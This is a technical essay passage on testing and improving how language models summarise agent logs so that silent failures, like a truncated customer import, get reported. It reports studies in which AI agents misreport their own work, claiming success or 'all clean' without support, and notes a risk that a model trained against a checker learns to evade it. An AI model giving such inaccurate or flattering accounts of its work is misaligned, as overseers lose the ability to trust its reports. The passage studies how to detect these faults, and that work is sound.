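| Loud | `FAIL import truncated: read 48210, wrote 31904` |

All three lines have the same number of characters and the same place in the log, so length and position can't explain a difference between the summaries.

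Facts that appear more than once are harder to remove. If a later line records that duplicate removal began with 48,210 rows, the silent version contradicts itself. The tester then has to change that line too, or choose an entry that no later line depends on. Fox and colleagues had this problem with clinical notes, where 32% of the facts they mapped appeared in more than one place. They made 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, and a panel of models accepted only 71. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

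The anomaly must also be visible from the log alone. If the log didn't record how many rows the import read, no reader could report the shortfall, and the test would count an unavoidable miss against the model.

A fourth version would test whether the summary explains the shortfall correctly. It has the same two counts, plus a line showing that a filter excluded 16,306 closed accounts. A good summary would mention the filter, and one that still reported lost customers would raise a false alarm.

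### Hits and false alarms

A summary of an altered log counts as a hit if it reports that the import wrote fewer rows than it read and doesn't explain the difference away. A summary that gives both counts but attributes the shortfall to removing duplicates is a miss. A summary of a clean log counts as a false alarm if it reports a problem that isn't there.

Suppose the tester makes 100 pairs of each kind from 100 clean logs. With the neutral request, the model reports 92 of the loud anomalies and 55 of the silent ones, and raises 10 false alarms on the clean logs. Signal detection theory combines hits and false alarms into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d prime"):

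d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, positive for higher proportions and negative for lower ones. Here z(0.92) is 1.41, z(0.55) is 0.13 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so

d′ for loud anomalies = 1.41 + 1.28 ≈ 2.7

d′ for silent anomalies = 0.13 + 1.28 ≈ 1.4

A model that flags nearly everything gains nothing on this measure. If it reports a problem in 95% of the altered logs and 95% of the clean ones, the two terms cancel and d′ is zero. (At exactly 100%, z is infinite, so analysts use a slightly lower figure.) A model that reports 90 of the 100 silent anomalies but raises 45 false alarms has a d′ of 1.4, the same as the model that reports 55 and raises 10. The model with more false alarms reports problems more readily but is no better at telling altered logs from clean ones.

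*Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion* (2025) found that small models without extra knowledge about a system labelled nearly all its log events as anomalous. In Fox and colleagues' study, the judge that flagged 40.3% of the flawed notes and 31.8% of the clean ones has a d′ of only about 0.2. Both fact-listing methods have a d′ of about 1.2, so the one that caught more omissions did so mostly by flagging more overall.

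The request that implies success can affect the results in two ways. In this invented example, the model becomes less willing to report problems of any kind:

| Request | Loud anomalies reported | Silent anomalies reported | False alarms | d′, loud | d′, silent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 92 | 55 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Implies success | 83 | 37 | 4 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

The model tells good logs from bad ones as well as before, but needs stronger evidence before it mentions a problem. If false alarms had stayed at 10 while reports of silent anomalies fell to 37, d′ would have dropped to about 0.9, which would suggest that the expectation had made the model worse at telling the logs apart. Readers learn of fewer failures in both cases, but the need for stronger evidence might be easier to fix, by asking the model to report weaker suspicions too.

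With 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the silent d′ with the neutral request runs from about 1.0 to 1.8, so the test could not detect a small effect of the wording.

A high d′ also doesn't make each warning reliable. If five of the 100 nightly imports fail silently, the model with a d′ of 1.4 would report about three of the failures and raise between nine and ten false alarms, so more than three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong. The test uses equal numbers of clean and altered logs to measure the model well, so its results need to be adjusted for the actual failure rate before they can describe ordinary use.

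### Changing the source but not the summary

The paired test needs a new summary for each version of the log. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) instead keeps one summary fixed, replaces a single fact in its source, and measures how much less likely the summary becomes. The replacement should make the summary less likely if the summary includes the fact, and should make little difference otherwise.

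A scoring model goes through the summary's T tokens in order and gives the probability of each, based on the source and the tokens before it:

fit = (1/T) × sum of log p(token, given the source and earlier tokens)

dependence = fit with the original source − fit with the changed source

A low dependence suggests the summary omits the fact. Suppose a tester changes "wrote 31904" in the log to "wrote 33517". For a 20-token summary that includes the figure 31,904, the probability of that figure might fall from 0.5 to 0.00001. If we treat the figure as one token and ignore changes in the other tokens' probabilities, the dependence is ln(0.5/0.00001)/20, or about 0.54. For a summary that gives no row counts, the dependence would be close to zero.

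Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of summaries of meeting transcripts, using four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One summary in each pair included a specific fact, such as "nearly three quarters of primary schools", and the other left it out or made it vaguer, as in "a large share". They replaced each fact with up to three alternatives and averaged the results. The AUROC (0.5 for guessing) was between 0.764 and 0.825, depending on the model. The best method that only compared texts scored 0.640.

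As a check, the researchers also gave each summary a replacement meant for a different one. AUROC fell to between 0.533 and 0.553, so the method responds to the fact in question and not to just any change in the source. With single replacements, it worked best on quantities, at 0.888, which is encouraging for row counts, though there were only 20 such pairs.

This test is too sensitive to wording, however. Replacing "simple" with "straightforward" in a source hardly changes its meaning, but it can make a summary that repeats "simple" less likely. When the researchers subtracted the average effect of such paraphrases, AUROC dropped to between 0.591 and 0.624.

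The method needs the probability of every token in an existing summary, so a service that returns only generated text can't do the scoring. The summary can come from any model, since the scoring models in this test had not written the summaries. The test cut each source to 3,500 characters, far less than a 400-line log.

Someone also has to choose which fact to replace, so the method can't find an unknown anomaly. It wouldn't help much against a summary that explains the gap away, either. That summary contains the figure 31,904, so changing the figure in the log would make the summary less likely, and the fact would count as covered. The method would be most useful for detecting summaries that omit the figure.

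### What a model judge should see

With 100 logs and six summaries of each, the paired test produces 600 summaries, and most testers will want a model to score them. But model judges can be lenient, for instance towards agents that end with a confident report. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) describes a related fault called rationalization bias, in which a judge adapts its verdict or explanation to something that isn't evidence.

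Five small open models acted as judges, comparing pairs of summaries that had the same content and were written by the same language model. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older program that copies sentences from the source. In one condition, the judge gave its verdict and was then told that the labels had been swapped. It changed its verdict in 76 to 85% of cases, depending on the model. This fell to between 5 and 22% when the judge first had to write notes with quotations from the texts and then score the summaries from those notes alone.

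No condition asked a judge for a second verdict without changing the labels, so some verdicts may have changed only because the judge was asked again. When wrong labels were present from the start, judges with the plain prompt hardly moved towards the summary that the labels favoured. Judges that wrote notes first correctly called most pairs a tie, which left them with fewer preferences to reverse. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and larger models may behave differently.

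When Tapwal and colleagues told judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency but gave them no fixed notes, the judges reversed their verdicts about as often as judges with the plain prompt. Padding and a confident tone also swayed them more. This is a concern for log summaries because the summary that tells the expected story is often the more confident one.

For the paired test, the judge should see the summary and two fixed questions: "Would a reader learn from this summary that the import wrote fewer rows than it read?" and "What other problems does the summary report?" The judge should quote the relevant sentences before answering. It should not see which version of the log the summary describes, which request produced it, which model wrote it, or what the agent claimed about its own work. The questions must be the same for all six summaries, because different questions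 would reveal which logs contain the anomaly. The tester can then count hits and false alarms by matching the answers to the log versions.

This works without the log only because the tester already knows what is wrong. Finding other errors requires the full log. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), which examines problems that users reported with agents, points out that the evidence of a silent error may be in the tool log rather than the agent's final response. A log that the tester believes is clean may also contain a real fault, so someone should check each apparent false alarm against the whole log before counting it as one.

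A second round of scoring should also be independent of the first. In a study of summaries written for agents, Min and Chen did not show their automatic judge's scores to the language models that traced the failed runs. A second set of models repeated the work and reached the same conclusion in 40 of 44 runs about whether earlier tool outputs supported the relevant entry. People should still read a sample, including summaries that the judge passed, because models of the same kind may miss the same errors.

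A written rubric helps too. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade how important details were, the models agreed barely more often than chance (kappa of 0.177). With a written rubric and a different pair of models, kappa was 0.662.

### The closest published tests

There appears to be no published test that plants silent anomalies in long logs and scores the summaries. *RITE* (2026) plants silent tool errors in shopping agents' work, but measures whether the agent recovers and completes the user's request. In one case, an agent fetched the correct value again but later overwrote it in its reasoning.

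*SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) is the closest test of log summaries. It contains 90 artificial logs, averaging 56,000 entries, each based on a public report of a real incident. Models can analyse the log with code before summarising the incident. Two model judges then score the summary from 0 to 1 against a reference text.

GPT-5.4 scored highest of the 14 models tested, at 0.73. The strongest models usually reconstructed the overall chain of failure but were weaker at supporting it with evidence. In the GPT-5.4 summaries that scored worst for evidence, the main faults were leaving out or misreading critical log entries.

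These scores don't show whether a model would detect an unexpected failure. Every log contains an incident, and the model is asked for its root cause, which implies that something went wrong. Without clean logs, the test also can't measure false alarms. The judges don't see the log, so the scores depend on how well the reference text matches the log.

The benchmark could probably be extended to fill part of this gap. Its logs come from simulators that begin with normal operation and then introduce a fault. If a simulator continued normal operation for the same length of time instead, it would produce a matching clean log for each faulty one. The tester would still have to remove the error messages from the faulty logs and replace the request for a diagnosis with a prompt that doesn't mention an incident.

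## What makes summaries follow the log more closely?

A program can find the missing customers by subtracting two numbers, without a language model. Other remedies depend more on the model, such as requiring it to cite a log line for every claim or telling it to look for discrepancies. The remedies below are ordered from least to most reliant on the model noticing the anomaly. Researchers have mostly tested them on agents' answers and reports, not on log summaries.

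### Checks outside the model

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* tests SilentGuard, a guard in the harness, the code that runs an agent's tool calls. Besides finding the 10 public research services that ignored a misnamed filter, the study found that three services ignored a filter with a mistyped value, such as a bad date. Six of the 14 services it could test for page limits returned fewer records than requested without warning. In all, 11 of 15 services had at least one silent fault.

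SilentGuard tests counts with a rule that any correct service must obey:

count(A and B) + count(A and not B) = count(A)

Suppose a catalogue holds 160 tumour samples, and 120 of them passed quality control. An agent queries the number of tumour samples that passed, but the service ignores the quality-control condition and returns 160. The harness then queries the number that did not pass and the total number of tumour samples, and the service returns 160 both times. The counts for samples that passed and did not pass should add up to the total, but they add up to 320 instead of 160.

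SilentGuard runs this test on every condition in a query and repeats a failed query once. If the count fails again, the harness removes it from what the agent sees and from then on accepts only a count that has passed the test. If the agent keeps offering other numbers, the harness returns the answer that the count cannot be determined.

The study tested seven open models on 36 counting tasks with six types of silent fault, which persisted no matter how often the agent asked. It compared SilentGuard with warnings and with a model judge that either advised the agent or could block a count.

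| Protection | Wrong counts, faulty service | Correct counts, working service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Judge without the check's results, advising | 71.7% | 80.7% |
| Judge without the check's results, blocking | 70.8% | 83.7% |
| Judge with the check's results, advising | 71.2% | 86.5% |
| Judge with the check's results, blocking | 6.1% | 81.7% |
| Warning that the check failed | 70.1% | 86.3% |
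| Warning, plus permission to give no count | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard | 1.7% | 84.9% |

A judge without the check's results saw only a plausible number, so even giving it the power to block hardly helped. With the results, the judge flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but when it could only advise, agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of the runs it flagged. The agents had noticed the warnings, since their stated confidence fell from 1.00 in fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Agents seem to give a number by default. Allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" helped a lot on average, but the rate of wrong counts still ranged from 0 to 59% depending on the model.

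Newer models needed the guard too. Three GPT-5.6 models gave wrong counts in 70.2% of faulty runs without it and 0.5% with it.

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by withholding answers. When the service was faulty, the open models gave no count in 95.8% of runs with the guard, and their correct counts fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Some of that loss was avoidable, because one fault made the service ignore the word "not", which broke the guard's own queries even when the agent's count was right.

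The study calculates that, if a quarter of calls are faulty, agents with SilentGuard answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. Without it, they answer 90% and get 24.6% wrong. SilentGuard lowers the share of all tasks answered correctly only from about 68% to 65%, so most of the lost answers would have been wrong.

Some faults satisfy the rule. For example, a service that matches only the beginning of each value can count the wrong records consistently, so the two sides still agree. After finalizing the method, the study also tested six new fault types, running the harness without a model. Wrong counts fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and all the remaining ones came from faults the check could not detect. A variant that tried to repair failed counts recovered more correct ones, but 49 of its repairs were wrong and still marked "verified".

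A much simpler check can work as well as SilentGuard. On nine real services, agents with slightly wrong documentation gave a wrong count 89.8% of the time without a guard and 21.3% with SilentGuard. Comparing the names in each request with the service's published list of parameters instead gave a rate of 21.0%.

For the customer import, the equivalent check is

48,210 = 31,904 + rejected rows

The log records no rejected rows, so the two sides differ by 16,306. A script could add a fixed sentence to the summary, such as "Row check failed at line 212: 16,306 rows unaccounted for," and block any later step that deletes the old database. Passing the result to the model as a warning would be riskier, because agents in the study often gave the suspect number anyway.

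This check would raise a false alarm if the import had deliberately left out closed accounts. It would also pass some bad imports. If the old system had cut its export file short, the program would have read and written 31,904 rows. If the program had put every postcode in the telephone field, all 48,210 rows would have arrived, but with wrong contents. A row count from the old database would reveal the short file but not the misplaced postcodes.

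When no exact rule exists, the harness can learn an approximate one from good runs, for example that an import rarely rejects more than 2% of its rows. SilentGuard estimates the false-alarm rate of a learned rule as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of good examples on which the rule has held. It withholds a result only if the estimate is 1% or less, which requires at least 98 good examples, and otherwise only warns. None of the learned rules in the study reached that threshold.

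### Reports that cite their evidence

A summary also contains many statements that no formula covers. For these, a developer can require a supporting log line for each claim and, for each claim about an outcome, the action that verified it. The table applies these requirements to the import.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The import program exited with status 0 | Line 212 | Supported |
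| The program read 48,210 rows and wrote 31,904 | Line 212 | Supported |
| Every customer is in the new database | No step compared the two databases, and line 212 suggests otherwise | Not established |

Agents often cite real evidence for claims it doesn't fully support. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against their logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In a separate set of cases, one agent ran a code checker, kept only the output line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean". That line shows only that the checker ran, and a later check found a formatting error. Another agent reported that its fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested an older version.

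Yang and colleagues recommend stating, for each claim, the version it concerns, the test conditions, the supporting record and what remains unchecked. They have not tested whether such reports lead readers to better decisions. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) similarly distinguishes checks that can be settled from the log alone from those that require inspecting the files the agent delivered.

A system can verify the citations automatically. In *Actions with Receipts* (2026), each receipt holds the quoted text, its position in the source and a hash, which is a short code computed from the source that changes if the source changes. The receipt shows that the quotation is genuine but not that it supports the claim, so the line from the code checker would pass.

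Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, add a check of the meaning. Their system, Sauron, judges whether an agent's run met a list of criteria:

1. An investigating model searches the log and the final state of the files, then proposes claims, each with the location of its evidence.
2. A separate verifier retrieves the evidence from that location. Code compares exact values, and a model that sees only the claim and the cited passage judges the rest.
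3. The system accepts a verdict on a criterion only if verified claims support it, and it stores those claims as a receipt.

In one example, an agent's saved report gave a customer's Amazon spending as $1,147, while the account data in the log added up to $1,832.48. A reader with only the report would not have found the mismatch.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 637 pairs of runs, one faulty and one clean. It detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. Other verifiers did worse even with the full log, so access to the evidence was not enough. But Sauron needs someone to write the criteria first, and the 100 personal-assistant tasks in the main test averaged 26 criteria each. For the import, a criterion such as "the new database holds every customer" would direct Sauron to the missing rows, while "the report exists" would not.

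*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers evidence from the log before writing an explanation. The system splits the user's goal into requirements. At each step, a model proposes whether the agent is acting as if a requirement has been met, and whether the log shows that it has. Each positive answer must include a pointer to a log entry. Code discards invalid pointers and flags any requirement that the agent treated as met without evidence. Another model call then writes the explanation from the resulting structured report, without seeing the raw log.

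A human annotator built reference reports for 32 runs. On average, the system's reports reproduced 81.6% of the reference items correctly, compared with 6.1% when the same small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, filled in the whole structure from a single prompt. This gap probably overstates the benefit for ordinary summaries, because the structure is hard to complete in one pass and an item with any error counted as wrong. The ratings of the finished explanations are easier to interpret. People judged all 32 of the system's explanations at least partly faithful to the log, but only about half of those the model wrote directly from the log.

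The method could still fail on the import. The agent starts removing duplicates as if the import were complete. If the model takes the words "import completed" on line 212 as evidence, it marks the requirement as met and adds a valid pointer. Pointers make it harder for the model to invent details, but it can still misread the lines it cites. The system also can't explain anything that the log doesn't record.

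A structured report can get high ratings without being faithful. In *TraceSIR* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts rated reports on failed runs for qualities such as organization, error analysis and usefulness, and the paper's system scored 9.7% higher on average than Claude Code. Because all 150 runs had failed, the test does not show whether the system would report an unexpected failure. The system also shortens long tool outputs before analysing them, which could remove an important line.

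### Evidence for what a report leaves out

Claim checkers miss omissions, even when they are good at finding false claims. FaithDetector, the checker in Yang and colleagues' study of coding agents, compares the claims in a report with the preceding log. It found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Given a simple request to look for unfaithful claims, the same underlying model found 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of its flags were correct. The researchers caution that their annotations may share errors with the detector.

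*ClaimReceipt* (2026), a paper on records of agent evaluations, argues that verification needs a set of required items fixed in advance, so that missing ones can be noticed. For the import, a template could require the number of rows read, written and rejected at every step that moves data, and any omission would leave an empty field. But as with invariants, the template's author has to anticipate what will matter.

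In training, too, a model rewarded only for avoiding false claims can earn the reward by saying less. Yang and colleagues propose scoring three reports on the same run: one that overstates the result, one that is accurate and one that hedges too much. All three would get the same task score, but the accurate one should get the highest reporting score. Nobody has yet shown that training on such scores works, and the model might instead learn to evade an imperfect checker.

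### Detectors trained on earlier runs

A detector trained to recognize bad runs can choose which logs a person should read, without relying on the summarizer to detect problems. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* uses a word-frequency classifier this way to find false successes. When the classifier flagged the most suspicious 10% of customer-service runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best model judge. Half of the runs it flagged were false alarms.

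Such a detector partly learns writing style. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident tone, the verdicts of both detectors and judges changed in roughly 20 to 25% of cases. In a new domain, the detector needed 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind to work nearly as well.

A second version, for AppWorld's simulated apps, used only the sequence of calls an agent made and reached an AUROC of 0.95. The warning signs included reading the same data repeatedly and then declaring success without changing anything. But this version seems to have separated false successes from admitted failures rather than from real successes, which is less useful in practice.

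Pathak and colleagues report even higher figures. Their best detector used 16 features of each run, such as the number of steps, the time taken and the tokens used, and classified 98% of runs correctly on one dataset and about 95% on the other. But they had labelled a run as anomalous if it contained an error, left the expected path or called any agent or tool more than once. Two of the most informative features were the total number of steps and the number of different steps, which together almost show whether a call was repeated. Most of the anomalies the detector missed were short runs that left the expected path without an error or repetition.

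A detector of this kind would probably miss the faulty import, because the agent ran the usual commands in the usual order and every one succeeded. At most, writing fewer rows might have made the run slightly shorter. A detector that also used row counts could do better. Even then, it would only flag the run as unusual, and someone would still have to find line 212.

### Giving the log more weight during writing

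Another approach changes how the model chooses each word. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which calculates the model's scores for the next word twice, once with the source and once without it. (Strictly, the scores are for tokens.) It then combines them:

score(y) = (1 + α) · logit(y | c, x) − α · logit(y | x)

Here y is a candidate word, c is the source, and x is the request plus the text written so far. A logit is the model's raw score for a word before it converts the scores into probabilities. The strength α is 0 for ordinary writing. In terms of probabilities, each word gets a weight of

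p(with source) × (p(with source) / p(without source))^α

Weight shifts from words the model would have expected without the source to words that the source makes more likely. In an invented example, α is 0.5 and a model is about to finish the sentence "The import was …"

| Word | Probability with the log | Probability without the log | Combined weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| complete | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.55 × √(0.55/0.80) = 0.46 |
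| partial | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 × √(0.40/0.10) = 0.80 |

Ordinary decoding favours "complete", but the combined weights favour "partial", which would have a probability of about 64% if these were the only two words available. Any α above about 0.18 would rank "partial" first.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on models that are now old. On passages with swapped names, it raised the share of LLaMA-30B's answers that followed the passage from 9.6% to 37.7%. It also raised an automatic score for factual consistency in the same model's one-sentence news summaries from 47.7 to 66.4. The 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, which was already trained to follow instructions, improved much less on the swapped passages, from 73.0% to 77.1%, and its accuracy on unaltered passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. Recent models that already follow their sources well may gain as little.

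That loss shows that a fixed α pushes the model away from its expectations even when they are right. Later methods try to intervene only when needed. AdaCAD, as described in *CoRect* (2026), sets the strength for each token based on how much the two sets of probabilities differ. *CoCoA* (2025) applies another adaptive method to summarization and reports strong results. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) treats the earlier methods as special cases of a broader family that accounts for the conflict. *Accept or Repair* (2026) keeps an initial answer if the passage supports it and otherwise uses the contrast to repair it.

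These methods need the model's next-token probabilities, both with and without the source. A developer who runs an open model can get these probabilities, but a service that returns only finished text doesn't provide them.

Context-aware decoding also amplifies the effect of misleading evidence. If exit status 0 and the words "import completed" raise the probability of "complete" from 0.60 to 0.90, the method raises it further. The developer also has to decide what counts as the source. If c includes the agent's plan as well as the log, the method amplifies the influence of both. Putting the plan in x, so that it appears in both calculations, should reduce its influence, though apparently no one has tested this on logs.

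### Asking for expected and observed values

The cheapest remedy is a better prompt. Instead of "Summarize this log", the developer could ask the model to fill in a row like this for each step before it writes anything:

| Step | Expected | Observed | Line that explains the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Import | 48,210 rows written | 31,904 rows written | None |

The last column discourages the model from blaming duplicates, because the model would have to cite a line recording that they were removed before the import finished. No published study has tested this exact prompt on log summaries, and the evidence on similar instructions is mixed.

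The most encouraging result comes from *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), which planted faults in the runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged, and a 14-billion-parameter judge given only the user's request and that reply could not distinguish these runs from clean ones. When the same model was also given the steps and told to check each one, it flagged every fault of these four types and none of 100 clean runs. Because the steps and the instruction were added together, the improvement can't be credited to the instruction alone. The simulated desk also followed fixed rules, which probably made its steps easier to check than those in a real log.

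General instructions have done much worse. In Kraishan's trials, a one-line reminder to check each result did not improve detection, and the models that Zahraei and colleagues tested still misreported disagreeable documents when told to report only what was in the text. In the SilentGuard study, 72.3% of counts were wrong with a checklist and 73.3% with a caution about faulty tools, compared with 74.0% with neither. A checklist did not improve the performance of Advani's best judge.

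An instruction can also make a model less accurate when nothing is wrong. When the SilentGuard study told the three GPT-5.6 models to run the count check themselves, they gave wrong counts in only 4.5% of faulty runs. But when the service worked, their rate of correct answers fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they mostly refused to give a count.

These results differ partly because the tasks offered different evidence. The agents that queried faulty services received a single plausible number, so a closer reading could not have revealed the fault. Line 212 of the import log contains both counts, so the prompt that specifies which numbers to compare should help more there than a general instruction to be careful.

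The table can still fail if the model takes the expected value from the wrong place. It might copy 31,904 into both columns, or write "all customers" in each. If the export file had been cut short, the log would show 31,904 rows both read and written, and even a careful model would find no difference. A script can guard against copying errors by filling in the numbers and the difference between them, so the model only has to look for a line that explains the difference.
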